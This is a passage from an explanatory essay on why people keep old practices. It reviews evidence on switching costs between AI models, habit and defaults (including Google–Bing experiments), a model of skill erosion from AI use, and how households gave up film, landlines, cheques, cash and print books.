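This measures inertia, meaning staying with the present option when another would be better, whatever the reason. It doesn't necessarily measure switching costs. At $30 an hour, $2,032 would pay for 68 hours of work, and comparing three plans with the same doctors should take far less time than that. The employees also lost the money every year, while they would have had to fill in the forms only once. Many of them probably never looked at the new prices. Handel's comparison can rule out taste, but it can't separate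 people who weighed the nuisance of changing from people who didn't think about it.

A reform that removes one particular cost on a known date gives more direct evidence. American businesses used to lose their toll-free numbers if they changed telephone company, so switching meant telling every customer and reprinting every advertisement. Number portability let them keep their numbers. Farrell and Klemperer cite Viard's study of how this affected prices, which allowed for customers who think ahead, while most of the other estimates in their survey assume that customers consider only the present.

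Even so, it is hard to judge the size of switching costs from prices. Switching costs give sellers a reason to charge existing customers more and also a reason to discount heavily to win new ones, so in theory the average price can rise or fall. Counting the customers who left once they could keep their phone numbers would better show how many the old rule had been holding back.

### Changing from one AI model to another

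Some buyers of AI models face almost no switching costs. On OpenRouter, a buyer can replace one model with another by editing a single string of text. If switching costs are what usually keeps customers in place, these buyers should switch quickly when a better model comes along.

OpenRouter's users do seem to switch models. Zhang and colleagues followed 62 model versions that were among the most capable tenth on sale when they were released. The median version lost half of its share of OpenRouter's revenue within twelve weeks of its launch period, and after a year it had about 4% of that share left. Newer versions from rival companies took most of what it lost.

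A falling share can overstate how many customers moved, however. Paid revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over a typical leading version's first year. The median leading version still on sale at the end of that year earned only 8% less than it had soon after launch. Much of the lost share may have been new business that went to newer models, while some existing customers stayed. Growth can't explain the fastest declines. Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost three-quarters of its share within four weeks of its successor's release in February 2025, and the platform's revenue usually grows by less than a quarter in that time. Most of the loss must have come from customers who left the model, although many could have moved to another Anthropic model without changing supplier.

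Even when the edit is a single line, switching models takes further work. Zhang and colleagues estimate that customers complete a third of their response to a new release within three weeks and two-thirds within about two months. They attribute the delay to testing, since a developer has to try the new model on her own work and adjust the software around it before she can rely on it.

A leading version's share halves in nine weeks in programming, but in translation it did not decay over the first year. Editing the string is just as easy for a translation service, so the difference probably lies in how much customers gain by switching. Demirer and colleagues found that translation customers used less capable models than buyers in any other category and paid an average of 17 cents per million tokens read. If an old model already translates well enough, a better one adds little, and a G near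 zero can keep a customer in place even when S is also near zero.

Zhang and colleagues found that translation customers keep adopting a new version for most of its first year, which hides any departures. When the researchers measured from each version's peak instead of its launch, the share did fall, but at only about a third of the rate their demand model predicted.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, because many use the service to be able to switch. The twelve-week figure therefore describes the buyers most likely to leave. It leaves out two large groups, big companies with negotiated contracts and people who use an AI company's own app. Zhang and colleagues expect the big companies to switch more slowly because they have tested their systems around a particular model. App users often change models without choosing to, because the company usually replaces the standard model when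 a new one comes out.

A company can't keep using an old model indefinitely, even if it wants to. Zhang and colleagues found that developers stop serving a version a median of 16 months after its release. A firm that spends four months testing a model may get only a year of use from it, and must then incur part of the switching cost again.

### Whether firms and households are locked in

Outside OpenRouter, most firms seem to settle on one model. Using records from Microsoft's Azure, Demirer and colleagues found that just over half of firms used a single model in a given month of mid-2025, down from more than three-quarters two years earlier. Most firms that used several still did over 90% of their work on one. The researchers conclude that these firms used their other models mainly for experiments.

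This concentration is weak evidence of high switching costs. A firm that moved all its work to a new model once a year would still appear as a single-model firm in eleven months out of twelve. The Azure data are also of little use for studying changes of supplier. OpenAI's models were the only ones widely used on the service at the time, so a firm with three models probably had three from OpenAI.

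Lower prices alone have not drawn all customers away from more expensive AI suppliers either. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, reports that use of closed models kept growing in the eighteen months after DeepSeek released its much cheaper R1. Taboga lists switching costs among the factors that protect established suppliers, along with trust, the capacity to serve many customers, and the bundling of AI with other products. As with the cereal buyers, the fact that customers stayed does not show which of these factors kept them.

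Consumers spread their use more widely. Zou (2026), in *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June 2026. Four in five had tried a second assistant, and about 43% relied on different assistants for different tasks. Claude, for example, was the main assistant for 7% of all users but for a third of those who used AI for coding.

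Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) report in *Beyond Benchmarks* that 82% of their 170 respondents used two or more assistants. They recruited mostly through technology forums, which attract people who like trying things. They take the result to mean that switching costs are negligible, but using several assistants is not the same as leaving one. A person with three assistants has had to learn each of them and may never have moved her files or history out of any.

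Zou's survey offers weak evidence that switching costs are not the main reason people stay with one assistant. Users whose main assistant was Gemini rated switching costs lowest, yet they were the least likely to divide their tasks between assistants: 38% did, compared with 51% of those whose main assistant was Claude. The Gemini users may be content with Gemini, or may not have thought about using another assistant.

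Stored personal memory could change this. Many assistants now keep a record of past conversations, preferences and uploaded files, which Zou describes as raising switching costs. The record becomes more valuable the longer someone uses the assistant, whereas the effort of learning to use it is greatest on the first day and then ends. Someone who has spent two years telling an assistant about her children's allergies, her finances and how she likes her letters written would have to tell a rival assistant all of it again, and she will have forgotten some of it.

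Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that this imbalance gives the company power over the user, because only the company can reconstruct their shared history. The paper is conceptual and has no data, so it doesn't estimate how much the stored record is worth to anyone. The switching cost would shrink if people could export their records in a form that other assistants can read. A user who pays for two assistants and talks to both has already made part of the transfer.

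If memory does make leaving expensive, low prices today are less reassuring. In the simplest model that Farrell and Klemperer describe, sellers can't promise future prices, and they compete hard for customers who will later find it costly to leave. Say an assistant costs $100 a year to provide and leaving it would cost the user $60. In the second year the company can charge her just under $160, because switching to a rival that charges $100 would cost her $160 in total. Companies expect this extra $60, so they compete for her in the first year until the price falls to $40. She pays $200 over the two years, the same as she would without a switching cost, but the first-year price makes the service look much cheaper than it is.

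Switching between AI suppliers is a different decision from giving up an older practice. A developer who changes models on OpenRouter by editing a string has already built her software around language models, so we can infer little from her speed about how quickly a bookkeeper who still writes every letter herself will adopt AI. Easy switching between suppliers does help the bookkeeper indirectly. If most of what she learns with one assistant works with the next, she risks little by choosing the wrong one and has less reason to wait for a clear winner before starting.

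## Habit, inattention and defaults

Suppose the bookkeeper decides that the AI tool is worth the trouble, learns to use it, loads her templates and plans to draft every letter with it. On Monday a client is late with his receipts. She opens last month's reminder, changes the name and date and starts typing, as she has for ten years, and is halfway down the page before she remembers the tool. She had already done the work of switching and prefers the new way, so neither switching costs nor her preferences can explain why she used the old one.

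In *Habit slips* (2016), Labrecque, Wood and colleagues asked 150 Americans to name something they had bought in the past six months and meant to use regularly but hardly ever used. The answers included a juicer, a waffle maker and a picnic basket. For a quarter of these products, people said they had slipped back into an old habit. A lower price would not have prevented this, since they already owned the product.

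### Two meanings of habit

Psychologists call an automatic response like the bookkeeper's a habit. Wood and Neal (2007) write in *A New Look at Habits and the Habit–Goal Interface* that its trigger, or cue, can be a place, another person or the action just before it. Someone may first buy a newspaper with her morning coffee because she wants the news. After many mornings, just seeing the barista makes her reach for the paper. Her goal created the habit but no longer controls it, so a new goal, such as saving money, does not quickly undo it.

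In a cinema experiment, Neal, Wood and colleagues (2011), in *The Pull of the Past*, found that people with a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema kept eating it when it was stale, even though they said they didn't like it. People with weaker habits ate according to how it tasted. Ji and Wood (2007), in *Purchase and Consumption Habits*, similarly found that people with strong habits of buying fast food, watching television news or taking the bus kept doing so over time, whatever they had said they intended.

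It is less certain how much of life works this way. In diary studies that Wood and Neal review, people repeated about 45% of their activities in the same place almost every day, but a person can do something daily and still think about it each time. In *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior*, Wood, Mazar and Neal (2021) also acknowledge an opposing view that goals still drive habitual behaviour.

To see how long a habit takes to form, Lally, van Jaarsveld and colleagues (2009), in *How are habits formed*, asked 96 volunteers to choose a healthy action, such as eating fruit with lunch, and repeat it after the same cue every day for 84 days. The volunteers regularly rated how automatic it felt. The researchers then fitted a curve to each person's ratings:

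y = a − b · e^(−cx)

Here y is the rating on day x, a is the level at which it flattens out, b is the distance from the starting point to that level, and c is how quickly the rating approaches it. Early repetitions add the most. The curve fitted well for 39 of the 82 people with enough data. Those 39 took between 18 and 254 days to reach 95% of their final level, with a median of 66 days. The longest times are projections, because the study stopped at day 84. On this curve, someone who starts from zero and takes 66 days to reach 95% of their final level reaches half of it after about 15 days.

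Singh, Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Form a Habit*, reviewed 20 studies of health habits, only four of which had measured how long a habit took to form. Two of these gave medians of 59 and 66 days, and a third gave a mean of 154 days for stretching in the evening. The evidence is weak, because Singh and colleagues rated 11 of the 20 studies as having a high risk of bias, and the measurements rely on people's own reports of how automatic something feels. The studies also followed people building a habit they wanted, so they don't show how long an old habit lasts once a person wants to break it.

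Economists usually use "habit" in a different sense, in which past use of a product raises the value of using it now. Each use adds to a stock of experience that fades slowly, and the larger the stock, the more a person gets out of the next use. She may think carefully about every purchase and still choose the familiar product because she has come to like it more. "Acquired taste" is a better name for this kind of habit because it keeps the two ideas apart.

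Acquired tastes can last for decades. Bronnenberg, Dube and Gentzkow (2012), in *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, studied the groceries of people who had moved between places with different leading brands. A summary by the Marketing Science Institute (2023) gives the example of someone moving from a market where Maxwell House coffee leads to one where Folgers does. On arrival, movers closed 60% of the gap in brand shares between the two places. The rest closed so slowly that half of it would remain after 27 years. If Folgers had 20% of sales in the old place and 60% in the new one, movers would buy it 44% of the time at first and 52% after 27 years.

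Moving house removes many old cues, such as the layout of the shop, so taste is a more likely explanation than automatic behaviour. A familiar tin on a new shelf is still a cue, though. But 27 years is a poor guide to how long people would resist a much better product, because two brands of coffee are close substitutes and a mover who keeps buying the old one gives up very little.

### How to tell the explanations apart

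A person may keep to the old way out of habit or acquired taste, because of a switching cost, or because she hasn't thought about changing. She may also have a settled preference for the old way, or believe the new way is worse than it is. These reasons look alike until something changes. The table shows what each would lead her to do.

| Why she keeps the old way | The new way gets cheaper | The default changes to the new way | Something interrupts her routine |
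|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | Little happens while the cue remains | She goes along if her usual action now leads to the new way | She may change if the cue has gone |
| Acquired taste | She responds a little at first and more later | She changes back | She goes back |
| Switching cost | She changes once the gain covers the cost | She stays unless going back is worth the cost | She may stay, having already paid the cost |
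| Inattention | Nothing happens until she notices | She stays until she notices | She looks again and takes what she prefers |
| Settled preference | She changes if the saving is large enough | She changes back | She goes back |
| Mistaken belief | She changes if the saving is large enough, and may then stay | She may find she likes it | She may find she likes it |

Wood and Neal describe a study of students who transferred to a new university. Everyday habits, such as reading the newspaper, broke down when the move changed the setting for them. The students' intentions could not account for the disruption, and a settled preference for reading the paper would have survived the move.

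### The London Underground strike

On 5 and 6 February 2014, a strike closed 171 of London's 270 Underground stations for at least part of the time. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation* (2015), Larcom, Rauch and Willems used electronic ticket records to follow 18,113 people who commuted every working morning for four weeks around the strike. They compared commuters who had to leave their usual route during the strike with those who did not.

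Most people went back to their old route. But among commuters who had made exactly the same journey every morning before the strike, those who left their route during the strike were 5.4 percentage points more likely than the rest to be using a different one at the end of the study. The difference was 2.6 points when Larcom and colleagues defined the affected group as everyone whose usual station had closed, which depends less on the commuters' own choices. They consider this estimate too low because it misses people who lost a station where they changed trains.

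Affected commuters cut their travel time by about 20 seconds each way on average. If the few who switched routes account for all of that saving, each of them saved about six minutes. The better route was already available at no extra charge, and trying it would have taken one morning. Larcom and colleagues calculate that these commuters would have been right not to experiment only if a single day's trial cost them more than £380.

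Larcom and colleagues conclude that people had lacked information. Commuters were generally more likely to change route in areas where the Underground map distorts distances most, and there are signs that people on slow lines also changed more. A new habit is an unlikely cause, since a two-day strike is too short to form one. An old habit may have played a part, because a person who takes the same train without thinking doesn't learn about other routes. The records cover only six working days after the strike, so some who changed may have returned to their old routes later.

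### Three ways to move people from Google to Bing

The clearest test of the explanations comes from web search, where competing search engines are free and changing the default takes about a minute. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (2026), Allcott, Castillo and colleagues recruited American desktop users in spring 2024, nearly all of whom used Google, and recorded their searches with browser software. The final sample had 1,461 people. The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to several groups, three of which matter most here.

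A survey required the first group to choose a default search engine and then guided them through the settings. This removed both hassle and inattention as reasons not to switch, yet only 1.2% chose Bing.

Another group was offered money, usually $10, to use Bing for two weeks, and then faced the same choice. Of those who accepted and switched, 33% kept Bing. Two months after the start, Bing had 22% of searches in the whole group, including people who had declined the money, compared with 2.5% in the group that only had to choose, without two weeks of experience first.

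The third group could earn $10 by making Bing their default for two days, and nobody reminded them to change back. Four-fifths accepted. Among those who switched, Bing's share of searches was still 66% after a week and 46% after two months. When the researchers asked people why they had kept Bing, 38% said they preferred it, and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort.

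Allcott and colleagues fitted a model to these results in which some people never reconsider their search engine. Leaving out what people learn from use, the share of searches that goes to the engine that is not the default is

(1 − φ) · A

where φ is the share of people who never pay attention and A is the share of the others who would choose that engine. They estimate φ at 34% and find that switching costs are negligible. To see what this means, suppose one attentive person in five would choose Bing. With Google as the default, Bing gets 66% of 20%, or about 13%. With Bing as the default, it also gets everyone who isn't paying attention, and its share is 47%. Nobody's taste has changed between the two cases.

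The money worked partly as a price cut. Offering people $1 to use Bing for two weeks raised its share to 31%, $10 raised it to 64%, and $25 raised it only to 74%. Many people were therefore close to indifferent, but about a quarter of searches stayed with Google even at $25, which looks like settled preference. The lasting effect came from experience with Bing. Among people who kept using it after the paid trial, 66% said it was better than they had expected.

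People could give several reasons, and 57% said they had got used to Bing, which could mean that they had come to like it or had formed a habit. Two weeks may have been long enough to form one, because participants averaged about 11 searches a day. That makes some 150 repetitions, more than Lally's volunteers could manage in twelve weeks. The experiment can't separate getting used to Bing from learning that it was good.

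The study also sampled only people who take online surveys for money, and they may respond unusually strongly to $10. It did not cover phones, where changing a default may be harder.

### Status quo bias and the factor of nine

People may favour the present option even when they are paying attention and switching is free. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named this tendency in their 1988 article, *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*. In their questionnaires, some people chose among several investments for an inheritance, while others were told the money was already in one of them. An option was more popular when it was the existing arrangement. The choice was imaginary, so respondents had no habit to follow and nothing new to learn if they switched.

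This bias makes the search experiment harder to interpret. Google users who had to choose a search engine may have kept Google partly because they were already using it. After two weeks with Bing, some users may have kept it for the same reason.

In a 2006 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, John Gourville, a marketing professor at Harvard, argued that buyers overvalue what they already have by a factor of about three, while companies overvalue their own inventions by about the same factor. Multiplying the two gives nine, and people often cite the result as a rule that a new product must be nine or ten times better to succeed.

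The evidence for that rule is thin. The threes are rough figures that draw on loss-aversion experiments, in which, for example, people who own a coffee mug ask much more to part with it than others will pay to get one. Nobody derived the nine from a record of which products succeeded. It also describes the gap between the seller's view and the buyer's, not the improvement a buyer needs. By Gourville's reasoning, a buyer who weighs losses three times as heavily as gains will switch when the gains are three times what she gives up, so a small gain is enough if she gives up little.

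In the search experiment, a third of the people who tried Bing kept it, though hardly anyone would call it nine times better than Google. After the trial, people who had accepted the $10 still rated Google higher on average. Switching between free search engines is easy because a person loses almost nothing. The tendency Gourville describes may well be stronger for an accountant who would have to give up a spreadsheet she built herself. There is no good reason to apply the same multiple to both cases.

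### Defaults and trials for AI

A company can change people's behaviour by changing the default. Google does this by showing AI summaries in response to ordinary searches. Placing a chatbot beside the old page, as in the Behavioural Insights Team's experiment, has a much weaker effect because people still read the page by default.

The same reasoning applies to the bookkeeper. Her cue is a late client, and her response is to open last month's reminder letter. If her word processor offered a finished draft whenever she did this, her habit would lead her to the tool. Labrecque and colleagues found something similar in a four-week experiment with a spray for freshening clothes. People who gave little thought to their laundry tended to forget the spray, but forgot it less when they made it part of their existing laundry routine.

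Habits are strongest for tasks that people do often and in the same setting. These are also the tasks on which a time-saving tool most quickly makes up for the trouble of switching to it, so the bookkeeper has most to gain from AI on the routines that are hardest for her to change. She has no habit to break when she writes her yearly report to the tax office, but she also saves little by changing how she does it.

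A default can also leave people with something they don't want. Allcott and colleagues estimate that making Bing the default on every desktop browser would raise its share by 39 percentage points and leave the average user worse off by the equivalent of $73 a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would stay with Bing. Asking people to choose when they first install a browser would do almost no harm but would move only 1.3% of the market. They found it better to combine the two. Starting people on Bing and asking them to choose some time later would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off as before. An employer who wants staff to try AI could do the same by switching on AI drafting for a month and then asking each person whether to keep it.

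A trial can get people to use a free chatbot they already have for a task they don't yet use it for, which a further price cut cannot do. If they believe it would do the task badly, they can find out whether they are right only by using it. The findings on search engines may make this look easier than it is, though, because a person can judge a search engine within seconds by whether she finds what she was looking for. The bookkeeper's six test letters could easily miss a serious fault.

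### When going back becomes harder

So far the old way has stayed available to anyone who wanted it back, but that may not last if people lose the skill it requires. Lambiotte (2026), in *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, uses a mathematical model to study what would follow when people can do a task either by themselves or with AI.

Each person has a skill s between 0 and 1. Her work without AI is worth s, and her work with AI is worth b, which is the same for everyone. Skill grows with practice and fades without it:

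- without AI, s rises at the rate λ(1 − s)
- with AI, s falls at the rate λs

Each person occasionally compares herself with someone else, without looking ahead, and the better the other person is doing, the more likely she is to copy them.

In a population where everyone is an expert with a skill of 1, the first person to use AI earns b while everyone else earns 1. AI therefore spreads only if b is greater than 1, meaning that using it earns more than expert work.

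Suppose everyone has used AI for so long that their skill is close to 0, and one person stops. At first her work is worth almost nothing, while her colleagues still earn b. If she keeps practising, her skill after time t is 1 − e^(−λt), but she may return to AI at any point. Lambiotte shows that working without AI spreads again only if her average skill over the time she holds out is greater than b. In the main example, where people reconsider about once a week and skills take about five weeks to adjust, that average is 0.32.

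Experts adopt AI only if it is worth more than 1, but people who depend on it return to working without it only if its value falls below 0.32. Between those values, a population can remain either expert or dependent on AI. An AI tool worth 0.6, well short of an expert, would not spread among experts, but a population that already relied on it would keep using it.

A period of low prices could move people from low to high AI use. In simulations where people occasionally chose at random, Lambiotte temporarily raised b from 0.6 to 1.2. Everyone returned to low AI use when the increase lasted 15 weeks, but when it lasted 17 weeks, the population stayed with AI in every run. If investors are now paying part of the price of AI, as some suspect, AI use could outlast the subsidy in this model.

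The speed at which people relearn a skill matters more for going back to older methods than the speed at which they lose it. Doubling the rate of relearning raises the threshold for return from 0.32 to 0.49, while changing the rate of loss does not affect the threshold. Faster loss does shorten the period of low prices needed to make people dependent. Refresher training would therefore make it easier to go back, whereas occasional practice during AI use would mainly delay dependence.

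This cost falls on people who stop using AI and grows the longer they have used it, unlike the switching costs in the bookkeeper's original decision. In the model, there is no cost to taking up AI.

Lambiotte did not fit the model to data, so the thresholds and the 17 weeks are illustrations. Some of the assumptions make dependence more likely than it probably is. In the model, skill can fade to zero, but someone who has written letters for twenty years will not forget how. Lambiotte also assumes that the value of AI-assisted work does not depend on the user's skill, but the property manager needs to understand leases to check a summary of one. If her understanding faded, her work with AI would get worse too, and she would have more reason to practise again.

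Some evidence suggests that the skills do fade. Lambiotte cites a study reporting that experienced endoscopists, the doctors who examine the gut with a camera, lost skill after using AI routinely. Other studies link habitual use of satellite navigation to poorer spatial memory, even in expert drivers, and find that automated flight planning weakens the skills it replaces. In the navigation studies, causation could also run the other way, since people with a poor sense of direction have more reason to use satellite navigation.

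Lambiotte notes that research on earlier technologies has measured how people learn or perform while using a tool more often than whether they lose a skill they already had. Predicting whether people will go back to working without AI requires knowing how fast a lost skill comes back, and that measurement is missing. An endoscopist who misses more lesions in the first week without AI may be back to normal by the fourth, and a hospital could then stop using the software after only a few weeks of extra misses. If recovery took a year, the hospital would probably keep paying for the software.

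## How quickly people gave up older technologies

Experiments on habits last weeks or months, so they can't show how long a whole population takes to give something up. Records of older technologies cover longer periods, and the longest compare countries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention.

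Few countries wrote down when their first telephone arrived, so the researchers inferred the date from the way use grew afterwards. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, give a simple version of the curve:

log Y(t) = a + g·t + b·ln(t − τ − D)

Y is the amount of the technology in use, such as the number of telephones, and τ is the year of its invention. D is the adoption lag, the number of years between the technology's invention and its arrival in the country. The last term climbs steeply just after arrival and then flattens. If two countries are otherwise alike and growth is slowing faster in one, the technology must have reached that one more recently. The height of the curve, a, reflects how intensively the country uses the technology after it arrives.

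Newer technologies have arrived sooner after their invention. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, put the average lag at 130 years for mechanical spinning (which dates from 1779), 49 for the telephone, 14 for the personal computer and 6 for the internet. In an earlier version of their study, Comin and Hobijn point out that lags shortened throughout the two centuries, so the trend began long before computers.

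Some of the shortening comes from how the lags are counted. Fink and colleagues estimate an average lag of 2 years for 4G mobile networks, which first went on sale in 2009. Their data end in 2023, so the longest lag they could measure was 14 years, and they got usable estimates for only 32 of their 139 countries. The starting date also matters. Their estimate for electric cars is 37 years, but it counts from a 1973 General Motors prototype that hardly anyone could have bought.

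The date a technology arrives is also a poor guide to how much people use it. Comin and Mestieri found that the gap in arrival dates between Western and other countries has narrowed while the gap in intensity of use has widened. After allowing for income, the average country used mechanical spindles about 83% as intensively as Western countries, but cars only 27% as intensively. A country can import its first cars within a few years and still lack the roads and credit that most households would need to own one. Comin and Mestieri mention both as possible obstacles but don't estimate their effects. Fink and colleagues see signs that the gap in use is closing for technologies invented since 1990, but the three technologies are all mobile networks, and their use is measured by how many people live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone.

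The data count telephones and tonnes of steel, so they don't measure how quickly people gave up older technologies. A new telephone may or may not have ended anyone's use of the telegraph. Comin and Mestieri say their theory is "silent about the phase out process". To check that obsolescence wasn't distorting their results, they dropped the years after use began to fall in the leading country, which are the years a study of displacement would need. This affected six of the 25 technologies.

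### Five things households stopped using

For a few household technologies, there are figures on the old practice or on homes that had switched to the new one. The table gives the dates when replacement reached 10%, 50% and 90%, some of them interpolated between surveys.

| Old practice | What counts as replacement | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour film, worldwide | Fall in demand from its peak in 2000 | Early 2000s | Mid-2000s | By 2010 |
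| Older light bulbs, US | Homes lit mostly or only by LEDs | 2016 | 2020 or 2021 | Not by 2024 (63%) |
| Landlines, US | Homes with only mobile phones | 2006 | 2016 | Not by 2023 (76% of adults) |
| Cheques, UK | Fall in number from the peak in 1990 | Early 1990s | About 2005 | About 2017 |
| Cash, UK | Share of payments made some other way | Decades earlier | By 2015 | 2024 |

Film was the only one of these technologies that people gave up quickly, meaning within five to ten years. The dates for film come from Shigetaka Komori, who ran Fujifilm at the time. He writes in *Innovating Out of Crisis* (2015) that world demand for colour film peaked in 2000 and fell to less than a tenth of that level within ten years.

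Price partly explains why people switched from film to digital cameras. If a roll of film and its processing cost $12 and a digital camera cost $300, a family that used ten rolls a year would recover the price of the camera in two and a half years. A family that used two rolls a year would need more than twelve years, yet such families gave up film as well. With a digital camera they could see a picture at once and send it to a relative, and a few years later their phones could take pictures, so they didn't need a separate camera.

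Most film cameras still worked when their owners put them away, so the durability of the equipment did little to keep people using film. As customers left, film became harder to use for those who stayed. Kodak stopped making Kodachrome film in 2009, and the last laboratory that could develop it stopped accepting rolls at the end of 2010. Digital compact cameras then declined too. According to CIPA, the camera makers' association, shipments of digital cameras peaked at about 121 million in 2010 and had fallen below 10 million by 2021.

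### Light bulbs

Changing to LED bulbs should be easier than almost any other switch. The new bulb fits the old socket, needs no learning and uses about a seventh of the electricity. According to the US Energy Information Administration's (EIA) *More U.S. homes used LEDs over other bulb types for indoor lighting* (2026), 4% of American homes used mostly or only LEDs indoors in 2015, and 63% did in 2024. EIA had earlier reported 47% for 2020.

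Early growth in LED use was a poor guide to later growth. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, fitted to the figures for 2015 and 2020, reaches 91% in 2024, but the actual figure was 63%. Counting every home with an LED would also have overstated how far LEDs had replaced older bulbs. In 2015, 29% of homes had at least one LED, according to LightNOW's *CFL and LED Use Growing in Homes* (2018), seven times the share that used mostly LEDs. By 2024, 90% of homes had at least one, but only 37% used LEDs exclusively.

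Falling prices probably did the most to start the switch to LEDs. An LED to replace an ordinary 60-watt bulb cost tens of dollars around 2011 and a few dollars by 2016. The short life of the old bulbs also helped. An incandescent bulb that lasts 1,000 hours and is used for three hours a day needs replacing within a year, and people shopping for a new bulb could find LEDs on the same shelf.

The switch to LEDs was slow to finish partly because some older bulbs take years to burn out. A cupboard bulb used for fifteen minutes a day can last eleven years. In 2015, nearly a third of homes mostly used compact fluorescent bulbs, the energy-saving kind that came before LEDs, and these often last seven years or more in a living room.

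American efficiency rules took the cheapest incandescent bulbs off the market between 2012 and 2014 but left halogen bulbs, which look and work much the same. The rule that removed most halogens did not take full effect until August 2023, after about half of homes had switched to LEDs. Regulation therefore narrowed the choice of bulbs but did not force people to switch. Nine years is also too short for the deaths of older householders to have contributed much to the change.

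### The landline

The figures on landlines come from a federal health survey, whose organisers wanted to know which people telephone pollsters were missing. *Wireless Substitution* (Blumberg and Luke, 2024) and its earlier editions report that 10.5% of American households had a mobile phone and no landline in early 2006. The share reached 50.8% in late 2016, according to *More Than Half of Americans Have Cut Landline Phone Service* (Pressman, 2017). By late 2023, 76% of adults lived in such homes, and the figure was rising by about 3.5 percentage points a year.

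Differences between age groups suggest that the move away from landlines came mostly from people changing their habits, not from older users dying. In 2006, Blumberg and Luke found that only 5.3% of adults aged 45 to 64 lived in mobile-only homes, as did 1.3% of those aged 65 and over. Everyone over 65 in late 2023 had been in one of those two groups in 2006. By then, 54.6% of them had only a mobile, so about half of the survivors had given up the landline after using one for most of their lives. Age still affected the pace, since the share was 90.1% among people in their early thirties.

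The count of landlines also understates how far people had stopped using them. While 75.2% of adults had their own mobile and no landline at home, another 14% had a landline but took all or nearly all of their calls on a mobile. Together, these groups made up the 89% of adults who had more or less stopped answering a landline.

Cost influenced who gave up their landline. In late 2016, 66% of adults living in poverty had only a mobile, compared with 49% of those on higher incomes, according to Pressman. These people already had a mobile and saved money by cancelling the landline, rather than choosing the mobile because it had become cheap. Where cancelling saved less, people kept the landline. In Britain, where most home broadband came down the telephone line and providers sold the two together, only 18% of households were mobile-only at the start of 2017, according to Verdict's *Have mobile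 phones replaced landlines?*.

Few of the habits that AI might displace involve a regular bill, so someone who stops using a search engine or writing her own letters saves no money.

### Cheques and cash

Americans wrote about 42 billion cheques in 2000 and 9.2 billion in 2024, a decline of 78%. Over the same period, cheques fell from 59% to 4% of payments other than cash, according to the Federal Reserve's *National Payment Volumes, Top-Line Data (CY 2015-24)*. The share fell more steeply than the number because card payments were multiplying. Even if Americans had gone on writing 42 billion cheques a year, the share would have dropped to about 16%.

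The decline in cheque use has also slowed, from 7.4% a year between 2015 and 2018 to 5.9% a year between 2021 and 2024. The average cheque rose from $945 to $2,653 over the whole period, which suggests that people gave up cheques for small purchases such as groceries sooner than for large payments such as rent. Card fees may be part of the reason, since a landlord who accepted cards at a fee of 2.5% would lose $66 on a payment the size of the average cheque. A bank transfer avoids the fee, but somebody has to set it up.

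Cheques have nearly disappeared in Britain. The national clearing system handled 76.2 million in the year to February 2026, 15% fewer than a year earlier, according to *Payment Statistics February 2026* (2026). The peak, in 1990, was about 4 billion. Banks sped up the decline in 2011 by ending the cards that guaranteed shops would be paid. They had also planned to abolish cheques in 2018, but dropped the plan in 2011 after protests, many on behalf of older customers and charities.

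Britain has moved away from cash faster than the United States. Cash fell from 45% of British payments in 2015 to about 8% in 2025, according to Crowdfund Insider's *UK Payments*. The average American made 14 cash payments a month in 2016 and six in 2025, according to Digital Transactions' *Fed Payments Diary* (2026), and Federal Reserve Financial Services describes the last three years as stable. Paying in cash costs shoppers nothing extra in either country, so the money they save by switching can't explain much of the difference. British shops adopted contactless cards early, and the limit on a contactless payment rose from £30 to £100 during the pandemic.

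Age may matter more for cash than it did for telephones. In Federal Reserve Financial Services' *2026 Findings from the Diary of Consumer Payment Choice* (2026), Americans aged 55 and over made ten cash payments a month and those aged 18 to 24 made two. Without data that follow the same people over time, it is hard to tell how many of the younger group ever formed a habit of using cash.

But hardly anyone has stopped using cash entirely. Three-quarters of Americans still carry some. In Britain, where cash makes up about one payment in twelve, 61% of people had used it in the previous two weeks, according to the cash-machine network LINK. STV News' *Cash expected to make up just 4% of payments by 2035* reports that the banking association UK Finance expects the share to halve to 4% by 2035 "but not disappear". An old practice can survive for years as a backup, even when it accounts for very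 little of the task.

### Why print books survived

Most American adults were still reading print books in 2021, 14 years after Amazon introduced its Kindle reader. In 2013 the accounting firm PwC had forecast that American e-book revenue would pass print revenue in 2017, which looked reasonable because e-book reading was growing quickly. According to the Pew Research Center, 17% of adults in 2011 had read an e-book in the past year, and 28% had in early 2014. Growth then slowed, and the share was 30% in 2021. Between 2011 and 2021, the share who had read a print book fell from 71% to 65%. Only 9% of adults in 2021 read digital formats (e-books or audiobooks) and no print.

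An e-book arrives in seconds, weighs nothing and has adjustable type. It is often cheaper than a printed book, though by less than early buyers expected. Amazon first sold many bestsellers at $9.99, but from 2010 the largest publishers began setting their own e-book prices, often at $12.99 or more. A reader who had paid for a device might save only a few dollars by buying the e-book instead of a new hardback, and nothing compared with a paperback. Digital photography, by contrast, had removed almost all of the cost of each picture.

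Price can't fully explain why people still read print, because many older and self-published e-books cost very little. (Publishers' revenue figures understate e-books because they miss much of the self-published market, but Pew's surveys of readers don't have this problem.) Switching costs can't explain much either, since people can learn to use an e-reader in minutes. Many readers appear to prefer paper. They can lend a print book, give it as a present or see it on a shelf, and some spend all day looking at screens. Habit may contribute, but a third of adults read both print and digital books in 2021. They had tried digital books and still read some books in print, which looks more like preference than inattention.

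Adoption of a cheaper, more convenient product can level off at a minority of users when the old product does something the new one doesn't.

### When nobody wants to go first

A reader can switch to e-books on her own, but a shopper who wants to stop carrying cash needs shops that take cards. Cards have what economists call a network effect, which means that a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. This effect can be an obstacle to switching even if the new product is free, better and easy to learn.

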